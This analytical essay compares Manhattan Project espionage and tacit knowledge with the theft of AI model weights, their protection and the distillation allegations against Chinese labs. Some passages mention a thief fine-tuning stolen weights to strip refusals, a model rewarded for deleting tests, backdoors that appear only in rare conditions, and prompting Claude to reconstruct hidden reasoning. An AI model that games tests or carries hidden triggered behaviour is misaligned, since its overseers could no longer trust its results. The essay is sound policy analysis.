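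These failures are a less clear case of missing tacit knowledge than Dennis suggests. Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, and its first bombs used uranium hydride in the hope of making weapons smaller. The staff could not have learned how to make that work from any document at Los Alamos. Foreign programs had far less access to American files, yet all seem to have succeeded with their first test, France and China with designs of their own. Unlike Livermore, which was trying something new, they aimed for a bomb that would certainly explode.

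A rival's records therefore seem to help most with repeating the rival's work, and much less with going beyond it. A state AGI project would need to do both. If AGI did not yet exist, the records would cover only earlier models.

### Three physicists and a library

In May 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, a test of how far beginners could get in designing a bomb from unclassified sources. The name referred to the worry that an unknown number of countries might follow the first few nuclear powers. The laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates, and Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. None of them had worked on weapons, and Selden could not remember having heard of implosion.

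The Nth Country team chose a plutonium implosion design over a uranium gun, which they could have finished much sooner, partly because implosion was more interesting. They had a final design by the end of 1966, after a total effort that Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, puts at three person-years. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Livermore weapons designer later told Dobson, a member of the team, that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, reads the report as an official admission that bomb design had essentially no secrets left.

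The success was probably real, though hard to measure. Two Livermore physicists checked the design with better software and concluded that the designers had no good grounds for confidence in the explosive power they predicted. But a bomb can miss its predicted power by a wide margin and still destroy a city, so the design may have succeeded even if the prediction was poorly founded. Censors have since removed most of the technical detail, and the Nuclear Museum notes that this leaves many questions about the results.

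The experiment is good evidence against a strong version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Capable physicists do not need an apprenticeship with experienced designers to produce a plausible first design. The physicists in the experiment had two advantages over Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of published work on shock waves, explosives and reactors, which covered much of what Oppenheimer's staff had learned by trial and error.

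The exercise did not test manufacture, because its rules let the three physicists assume that any material could be made in any shape. They avoided the problems with crucibles, cracked castings and shrinking lenses that had taken up so much of the work in Britain. They did not run their own experiments either. They wrote down the tests they wanted, and Livermore staff worked out what would have happened and wrote back. A real newcomer would need its own skilled experimenters. Livermore also reckoned that the three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

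One rule made the task harder than it would be in a real program. To prevent hints, even a raised eyebrow, the laboratory let the three communicate with its experts only in writing. Frank thought this deprived them of a "vital feedback process", the experience of defending their work to equally able colleagues. When he later introduced their briefings to officials, he said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

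### A delay that shrinks with time

Dennis concludes that missing know-how is a "show slower". A program without it will probably fail more often early on, spend more and finish later, but a determined government with enough time will succeed. This fits the record better than the view that blueprints are enough or that skills cannot spread. Pakistan, for example, reportedly received a proven bomb design from China and still took several years to master implosion.

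Skills also become easier to acquire as a technology ages. In the 1930s a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually had to hire someone who had built one at Berkeley, however many papers its staff had read. Today companies sell accelerators to factories. The standard method of copying DNA, the polymerase chain reaction, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands", and now runs in a machine that anyone can learn to use. But buying equipment does not always remove the need for skilled people. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and fast cameras for its bomb program in the 1980s, and a shortage of such people still held the program back.

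Neighbouring industries can supply some of the missing skill. Khariton and Zeldovich had studied explosives during the war, which helped them with implosion. Kurchatov still had to train people for an industry that did not exist. A Chinese state AGI project could draw on far more existing skill, because companies in China already train models close to the frontier.

### What it takes to train the next model

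The 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, argues that America's investment in AI will be wasted if China can steal the model weights or the "key algorithmic secrets". A thief with the weights could run the finished model, but building a better one requires several other kinds of knowledge, some easier to copy than others.

Companies keep their methods for choosing training data secret, but most of this knowledge can be written down. Developers decide which text to keep, how to remove duplicates and junk, and how much code or mathematics to include. They can compare two mixtures by training a small model on each. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that finding or creating data that improves a model is a major part of cutting-edge work. Publishing a model's weights does not reveal its training data, so a company can release the model and keep this advantage.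 But the filters are programs and the mixture is a list of numbers. A thief who copied both, along with the data, would have most of what the developer knew and would mainly lack the sense of what to change next time.

Some problems in a large training run take more experience to handle. For example, the model's error, which should fall steadily, may suddenly jump. Engineers can return to a saved copy, skip a batch of data or make smaller adjustments to the weights. Papers describe these remedies, and the code can include automatic safeguards. It is harder to tell whether the cause is bad data, a faulty chip or a flaw in the method, and a wrong guess can waste weeks of compute. Some laboratories outside the United States also have people with this skill, since Moonshot could not have trained Kimi K3 without them.

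Knowing how to run the cluster, the thousands of connected chips used for training, is the kind of know-how most tied to particular equipment. Engineers have to split the model across the chips, keep data moving between them and recover quickly when one breaks. Much of this is in software that a rival could copy, but the software is tailored to particular chips and networks. A Chinese project that switched from Nvidia to domestic chips would have to learn many of the faults and workarounds for itself, even with an American laboratory's complete code. The British team had a similar problem, because it knew what the finished part should look like but had no crucible to make it in.

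Reinforcement learning shows how fast a method can spread. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained the model, but several rivals had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One of them, DeepSeek, then described its method openly. Its September 2025 paper in *Nature* put the cost of the reinforcement learning stage at $294,000, as Talisman notes in *When the Commons Disappears*.

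Besides the method, a developer needs a large supply of tasks, each with a scoring system that is hard to cheat. If a system checks only whether a program passes its tests, it will also reward a model that deletes the tests. People who have seen many such tricks write better tasks. Epoch AI expects that developers with less compute will have to build these training environments themselves, because copying a stronger model's answers probably won't be enough. The finished tasks are files, so they can be stolen, but they soon become too easy as models improve.

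Choosing which experiments to scale up is the part of AI research closest to the weapons designers' judgment. Full-sized runs are too expensive to test every idea, so researchers try an idea on a small model and guess whether it will still help on one that costs hundreds of times more to train. Some ideas work only at small scale. Others bring larger gains as compute grows, such as the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Papers mostly report what worked, so knowledge of what failed stays with the people who tried it.

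Compute use at two Chinese developers suggests that published research does not replace a laboratory's own experiments. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, although they can read everything that other laboratories publish. Some of those experiments are presumably original research, so the figures don't show how much compute copying alone would take.

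### Months instead of years

Missing know-how seems to delay an AI developer by months, while it could delay a bomb program by years. Epoch AI's examples include the reasoning models and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights, and that they have narrowed the gap with the leading Western models despite much less compute.

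These cases may slightly overstate how easy copying is. Rivals were probably working on reasoning before o1 appeared, and laboratories that tried and failed get less attention. Russian developers can read the same papers and are still far behind, though they are also short of compute. But the best American and Chinese models are only months apart, so building them is unlikely to require a skill that only Americans have and that takes ten years to acquire.

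AI researchers can build know-how faster than bomb designers could. A nuclear test destroyed the instruments closest to it, cost a great deal and could not be repeated at will. A training run is logged at every step, and researchers can stop it, go back and try again, so they can gain experience as fast as they can run experiments. A laboratory can therefore use compute to make up for much of the know-how it lacks, but this is harder in a country that is short of chips.

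All this applies to companies that already train large models and whose staff talk to each other and read the same papers. A state project that started with new, isolated teams would have more to relearn, much as Livermore did.

### Can AI agents carry the skill?

AI agents that write code and run experiments could make some of this know-how easier to copy. A trained model may learn a skill from examples even if no one can explain the skill, and anyone with access to the model's weights can copy them exactly. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, by contrast, assumes that skills people cannot put into words can be transferred only through personal contact.

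Philosophers disagree about whether to call this tacit knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 argument that rule-based AI would fail because skill depends on having a body and being in a situation. It also cites a recent argument that language models can have tacit knowledge in at least one technical sense. For a state AGI project, whether the copied skill works matters more than what it is called.

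There is some evidence that AI can capture know-how that documents leave out. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models could infer unspoken knowledge from what experts did, put it into words and help novices learn it. An AI laboratory is a good place to try this because its researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Their code changes, abandoned runs and messages leave a far better record of their work than machinists at Los Alamos left of theirs.

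Agents cannot learn from what nobody recorded. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) points out that much of a project's history is oral, so software tools may have to work without knowing the reasons behind a design. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* argues that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one member. In a laboratory, this might include knowing whose doubts to take seriously or why everyone stopped believing in a promising idea. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) accepts that models absorb some tacit knowledge in training but predicts that what they still lack will limit their performance on frontier tasks.

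Agents will probably learn debugging and cluster work before the other skills needed to train a model, because they can quickly check whether a fix has worked. Judgment about which large experiments to run will probably take longer, since each laboratory has only a few full-sized runs to learn from. But once an agent has learned a skill from the staff, that skill is stored in a file that can be copied. Fuchs could hand over a description of the bomb, but not the skill of the workers who had cast its explosives. A spy who copied the weights of a laboratory's best research agent would also get some of the researchers' skill.

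## What a thief gains from stolen model weights

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the implosion bomb, and Soviet engineers still needed almost four years to make the plutonium and build one. Someone who stole a model's weights would have much less left to do. Weights are the finished product, so a thief with enough suitable chips could probably have the model working within days.

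*Situational Awareness* compares the theft of model weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb built at Los Alamos. A thief can run a model again and again, whereas a bomb explodes only once, so the comparison understates the loss in that respect. But it also overstates the loss, because the thief needs a data centre to run the model and wouldn't need one to use a bomb.

### What the holder can and cannot do

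The research institute RAND (2024) singles out the weights because they combine everything that was expensive about making the model: the compute, the data and the improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, a thief needs only two other things, compute for inference and the architecture, which is the structure that the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, as Fuchs could the design of a bomb, while nobody can memorize a trillion numbers. A thief might also be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

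The most immediate gain is the ability to run the model privately, where its owner can neither watch nor intervene. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a 186-page company document, describes a breach in which the weights were not taken. Contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the contractors had copied the weights.

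Running a model privately also protects the holder's own secrets. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a break-in, it ran an openly available model on its own machines. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this kept the attacker's data and the credentials referenced in it from leaving the company. An intelligence service would have even more reason to avoid sending its questions to an American company.

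The thief can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on chosen examples. This takes far less compute than the original training and can remove the model's refusals or adapt it to military work. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, and the thief would not run them.

The thief can then use the model to help with further AI development. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic heavily uses two models for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release one of them, Model 2. A state AGI project could use stolen weights in the same ways, and theft might be its only way to get access to an unreleased model.

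The weights do not include the training data, the training code or the reinforcement learning tasks, so the thief can adjust the model but can't repeat the process that produced it. *Situational Awareness* conceded in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe" would not help China much.

### Copying and running a trillion parameters

A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, would fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, if each parameter took up one byte. A 1-gigabit-per-second line would copy that file in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take a little over six hours.

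The size of the file helps the defender somewhat, since RAND expects large files to be easier to monitor. One of Anthropic's security controls limits how fast data can leave its systems. If such a limit held the thief to 1 megabit per second, copying the terabyte would take 93 days, which would give the company time to notice. The limit would do much less to protect written secrets. The 10,000 typed pages that Soviet spies collected would be roughly 25 megabytes as plain text, which a thief could copy at the same speed in under four minutes.

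A thief who has the weights still needs chips to run the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. With 100 billion active parameters, one token takes 2 × 10^11 operations. A chip that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations per second therefore processes about 1,500 tokens per second, or 130 million a day.

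The figure of 1,500 tokens per second per chip is an average across a group of chips, because a single chip cannot hold the model. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the thief would need at least eight of them for a terabyte of weights. A group that handles only a few requests at a time produces far fewer tokens per chip, because the chips spend most of their time loading weights from memory.

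A thief with 1,000 chips could run 15,000 AI agents day and night, enough for a large hacking or engineering effort, if each agent reads and writes a combined 100 tokens per second. The same chips could not serve a whole country, since 100 million people each using 20,000 tokens a day would keep more than 15,000 chips busy. The thief would also find it hard to make money from the model. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices for public access because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

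The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the compute the theft saves. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference. If the developer trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, the final run alone took about 1,270 chip-years, which would have taken the thief's 1,000 chips fifteen months. But if the next model needs ten times as much compute, the same chips would take more than twelve years to train it. A state that is short of chips could therefore have a frontier model and be unable to replace it.

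### How fast the prize ages

The Nagasaki bomb's design was four years old when the Soviet Union tested its copy. The Americans had better designs by then, but the old one could still destroy a city. Stolen weights also keep the abilities they had when they were stolen, but their value in a competition falls much faster than a bomb design's because competitors keep improving their models.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures this improvement with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, the frontier's horizon will grow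 by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months, and a stolen model with a 27-hour horizon will fall behind as follows.

| Months since the theft | Stolen model | Frontier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 1 |
| 4 | 27 hours | 58 hours | 2.2 |
| 8 | 27 hours | 126 hours | 4.7 |
| 12 | 27 hours | 272 hours | 10 |

A tenfold longer horizon does not make a model ten times as valuable, and a trend this steep may not last. But even if horizons doubled half as often, the frontier model's horizon would be more than three times the stolen model's after a year.

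Stolen weights are also worth less if the thief can get a nearly equal model for free. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Chinese models with public weights are closing the gap with the United States, and estimates of the gap range from four to eight months. A model stolen on the day of its release would therefore be ahead of the free ones for perhaps half a year. Stealing an unreleased model would gain more time.

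Some uses of stolen weights keep their value after better models appear. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten the encryption that protects communications. The agency also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a stolen model could repeat one of those discoveries, the thief could read old messages even after much better models had appeared.

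The thief might also avoid being left with an outdated model if the stolen one could do AI research and help build its successor. *Situational Awareness* treats this as perhaps the most frightening case. China could be far behind, steal an automated researcher and start improving AI at once, and "any lead the US had would vanish." This seems too strong. The victim would still have the same model, its data, its training code and probably more chips. A thief with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many agents and experiments, and would start to fall behind again, though from a much better position than before. The essay argues more convincingly that China might build data centres faster than the United States or take fewer precautions. In that case, a theft that only brought China level could be enough for it to pull ahead.

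### How well laboratories protect their weights

RAND's report sets out five security levels for model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level is meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Level 1 protects against amateurs and untargeted attacks. Level 3 should keep out criminal syndicates and other groups without state backing. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to protect against attackers who work for governments, and level 5 has to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's best intelligence services. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), such services have upwards of 1,000 specialists and can run operations for years.

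On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal writes that the newspaper got the rating from two unnamed people, that Reuters could not verify the report, and that Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither is fully at level 3.

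Anthropic said in its August risk report that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. In May 2025, it had narrowed the security standard for its more capable models to exclude all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. As Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy nevertheless names RAND's level 4 in its recommendations for the whole industry.

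The main drawback of higher security levels is that they slow down the work. Rosen's list of improvements, in Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, includes cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can see. A company that sells access to its model has to keep it online, which makes isolation harder than it was at Los Alamos. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would affect only small groups, since most staff do not need to read the full weights. *Situational Awareness* argues that a 10 percent slowdown would be worth accepting for the country, even if it would hurt a single company whose competitors did not slow down. That is a reason to expect companies to adopt too little security unless governments require more.

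Small teams of attackers have already got surprisingly far. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports. They were taking part in a bug-hunting program, according to Rao (2026) in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Breaking into a company is easier than getting its weights out, but an intelligence service would have more people and time than Hacktron did, and no program rules to follow.

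The motive for theft is also growing. US agencies say Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Anthropic's risk report notes that closing off such routes makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

There is no publicly documented case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. As of 2024, RAND counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both ended up on the public internet, whereas a spy would have kept them secret. *Situational Awareness* mentions the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI code from Google, but that case did not involve the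 weights of a finished model.

Still, the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Los Alamos caught none of its Soviet spies during the war. *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes that China downloads all American AI research and code every night.

The performance of Chinese models is evidence against a theft on that scale. If Chinese companies had the best American weights, they would have little reason to release models that are four to eight months behind. A security service might be withholding the weights, as Beria's withheld the MAUD report, but then the theft would be doing little for Chinese AI development.

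### Lead time for safety work

Ord uses the Soviet spies to criticize the AI safety plan of making AI more powerful first and working out how to control it just before it reaches general intelligence. Ord argues that even with Los Alamos-level security, key ideas would leak within about two months to two years. Rivals would soon catch up, leaving the leader "almost no lead time" for safety work.

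The American bomb program does not support the last step. Its ideas leaked at about that rate, yet the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years because the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plutonium plants. Leaked ideas eliminate a leader's advantage only if a lack of ideas was what held the rival back.

The argument applies better to stolen weights. Suppose an American company is eight months ahead of its closest rival and wants to stop building stronger models while it studies the one it has. Without a theft, it could stop for up to eight months before the rival caught up. If the rival steals the weights at the start of the pause, it catches up immediately, and any further progress it makes during the pause puts it ahead. How far ahead it gets depends again on chips and know-how. A rival that can run the model but not build the next one would still be level when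 the pause ended.

*Situational Awareness* describes a lead of one to two years as a reasonable margin for safety and a lead of one to two months as no margin at all. The current American lead over Chinese companies is between the two, so a single well-timed theft could eliminate most of the margin.

Ord admits that the Soviet success may have been unusual. Moscow had spy networks in place before the war and many willing recruits. By one estimate, about 150 people at Cambridge University belonged to communist cells. China probably has fewer sympathizers in American AI laboratories, though Ord suggests that a belief in open technology could lead people to leak secrets. Hackers can also steal a file without recruiting anyone, which Soviet intelligence could not do in 1945. Ord advises doing safety research alongside the rest of AI development, and this advice does not depend on exactly how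 fast secrets leak. A laboratory that postpones safety research is relying on its lead, which it may already have lost without knowing.

### Flaws that come with the file

A thief also gets the model's flaws. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its tests before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic missed the problem despite having the training data, the training tasks and the people who designed them, whereas a thief would have to look for it with only the weights.

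A thief would also have to worry about deliberate tampering. During the war the Soviet Union openly asked its American ally for purified uranium, and Ord recounts that the Americans sent some that was deliberately impure. A chemist can measure the purity of uranium, and Kurchatov could check stolen figures against experiments, but there is no comparably reliable check for weights. A model may behave well in every test the thief thinks of and still contain a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, whether it was planted or arose by accident in training.

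This gives a suspicious government a reason to limit how it uses a stolen model, and those limits would take away much of the benefit. Using the model to translate documents or search for software flaws is fairly safe, because people can check the results. Letting it write the code and training tasks for a successor is riskier, because a hidden flaw could end up in a model the project believed was its own.

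## Distillation as a way to copy a rival's model

A developer that cannot steal a rival's weights may still be able to train its own model on the outputs of the rival's model. This method, called distillation, requires little more than an account and a way to pay. During 2026, American companies and agencies accused six Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale. Both sides accept that distillation works, but they disagree about whether it is legitimate and how much of China's progress it explains.

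### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Researchers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher, and the model that trains on them the student. In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student trains on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. For a prompt x and a response y, the training software minimizes this loss:

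L = −Σ_t Σ_v q(v | x, y_<t) · log p(v | x, y_<t)

Here q is the teacher's probability, p is the student's, and y_<t is the part of the response before position t. The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The formula is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

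Suppose the text so far is "Take the tablets with", and the teacher gives "food" a probability of 0.6, "water" 0.35 and "milk" 0.05. If the student gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the loss at this position is about 1.02. The lowest possible loss is 0.82, which the student reaches only by matching all three probabilities. From this one position, the student can learn that "food" is most likely, "water" is a good alternative and "milk" is unusual.

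### Training on the teacher's text

Companies that sell access to their best models normally return only text. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, notes that a developer using GPT-5 or Claude as a teacher gets no probabilities and sees nothing of the model's internal workings. The usual substitute comes from Kim and Rush's *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), which dealt with machine translation. The developer runs the teacher on a set of inputs, saves what it writes, and trains the student as if those outputs were the correct answers:

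L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

This is the same loss as in the first stage of training a language model, except that the teacher wrote the text. In the example, the student might see "food" and learn nothing about "water". With unlimited samples for every prompt, the developer could recover the same probabilities from the text, but in practice it buys only one or a few. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the original method provides 100,000 numbers at each position, while the text provides one token.

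Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for this second method. The difference matters because results from the original method may not carry over to a developer who has only an account.

A student model can still learn a good deal from a teacher's text, including how to lay out a proof, when to test its own code, and what to do after a command fails. But a student that is much too small lacks the capacity to match the teacher. Epoch AI gives scores for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and for smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition for schools, R1 scored 79.8 percent, the student with 32 billion parameters 72.6 percent, and the one with 1.5 billion 28.9 percent. On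 a set of graduate-level science questions, the three scores were 71.5, 62.1 and 33.8 percent.

Even a student of the right size only imitates its teacher. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) tested students trained on a teacher's responses. The training made their answers more similar to the teacher's, and programs trained to tell the two apart became less accurate but still often succeeded. The responses also do not reveal the teacher's architecture, its training data or the methods used to build it, and the student learns only about the kinds of prompt the developer thought to send.

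The most valuable text for distillation is a model's step-by-step reasoning, which American companies now mostly hide from customers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek tried to get round this by showing Claude a finished response and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. The result need not be the reasoning Claude actually used, and *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) makes the general point that a teacher model's written explanations are not a true record of its hidden steps. But a plausible worked solution can still be good training data.

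A developer can also use the teacher to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning or to grade the student's attempts, neither of which requires the student to imitate the teacher's answers. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories used Claude for both.

### The 2026 allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers that run large numbers of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

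A larger accusation followed in June. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes a letter from Anthropic to two US senators about a campaign in which operators affiliated with Alibaba allegedly used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, covers both disclosures.

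| Company | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | agentic coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

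SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified these counts and that they cover different periods. The rows add up to 45.35 million, while SCSP's headline figure is 44.8 million. SCSP probably got the lower figure by adding Alibaba's 28.8 million to the "over 16 million" in Anthropic's February announcement, which was rounded down.

Such campaigns are hard to spot partly because each account's use can look ordinary. Alibaba's exchanges, spread over 45 days and 25,000 accounts, averaged about 26 per account per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might make. Anthropic found the earlier campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, synchronized timing and nearly identical prompts. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic has not published the records, though the evidence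 it describes sounds solid. It also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and used the same announcement to argue for restricting China's access to chips.

In September 2026 the US government made a broader accusation in an advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

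The agencies published no evidence of what Beijing knew. The best independent check is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The official documents encourage distillation as a cheap way to get AI into factories, and a policy package that eight government agencies issued in January supports it by name. None of the official documents contains an instruction to distil American models. Even so, Beijing was quite likely aware of the practice, if only because US officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in July.

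### The advisory's dates

The agencies' account of DeepSeek cannot be right as written. The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025. At most three of the twelve, the older versions of GPT-4, existed by then. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, and Grok 4 came out in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fall outside the agencies' own dates for the campaign, which run from late 2024 to mid-2025.

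DeepSeek kept updating both models in 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. That would make most of the list possible, but it would not support a claim about the original R1, which surprised Washington by coming close to OpenAI's o1. The list also leaves out o1, although OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting the hidden reasoning of its models. According to Just Security, OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and disguised where their requests came from. DeepSeek may well have distilled American models before R1, but the advisory is poor evidence for it.

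### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened to retaliate against any measures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

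The ministry is right that the practice is common. Anthropic itself calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other (Sokhansanj, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, 2026).

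Americans also build on Chinese work. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points to several prominent American products based on Chinese open models. The best-known is Cursor's coding model, Composer 2. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes that Cursor admitted using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base only after developers found the Chinese model's name in its software. But Moonshot had published the K2.5 weights for others to use, while the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts to do something Anthropic had forbidden. In its reply, the Commerce Ministry defends the technique but does not address the accounts.

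### How much text is 28.8 million exchanges?

If an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges total about 58 billion tokens. Developers use tens of trillions of tokens in the first stage of training a frontier model, and 58 billion is about 0.3 percent of a 20-trillion-token training set.

The assumption of 2,000 tokens per exchange may be too low. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000, because agents read files and write long pieces of code. At that rate, Alibaba would have collected between 288 and 720 billion tokens, or up to 3.6 percent of the same set. But many of those tokens would be files that Alibaba had sent in, and agents often resend the same material at each step, so the amount of new text Claude wrote was probably much smaller than the total.

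Even 58 billion tokens is a lot for post-training. Lambert says his team used 20 billion tokens of example responses to post-train Olmo 3. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek used only about 4 billion to pass R1's skills to the Qwen models. Small academic projects have used much less. In one that Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

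Such small amounts can be enough because the student already has most of the knowledge it needs. It learned programming languages and mathematics from enormous amounts of text in the first stage of training, but little of that text shows an agent working on a problem for hours, noticing a mistake and going back. A few thousand good examples can make that behaviour much more common.

The developer can also choose which examples to keep. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of programming problem 40 percent of the time, and the developer asks for eight solutions to each problem and runs them all. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6^8, or about 98 percent. After discarding the failures, the developer has a correct solution to nearly every problem, a better record than the teacher's on single attempts. This works only where a program can check the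 answer, as it can in coding, the main target in Anthropic's reports.

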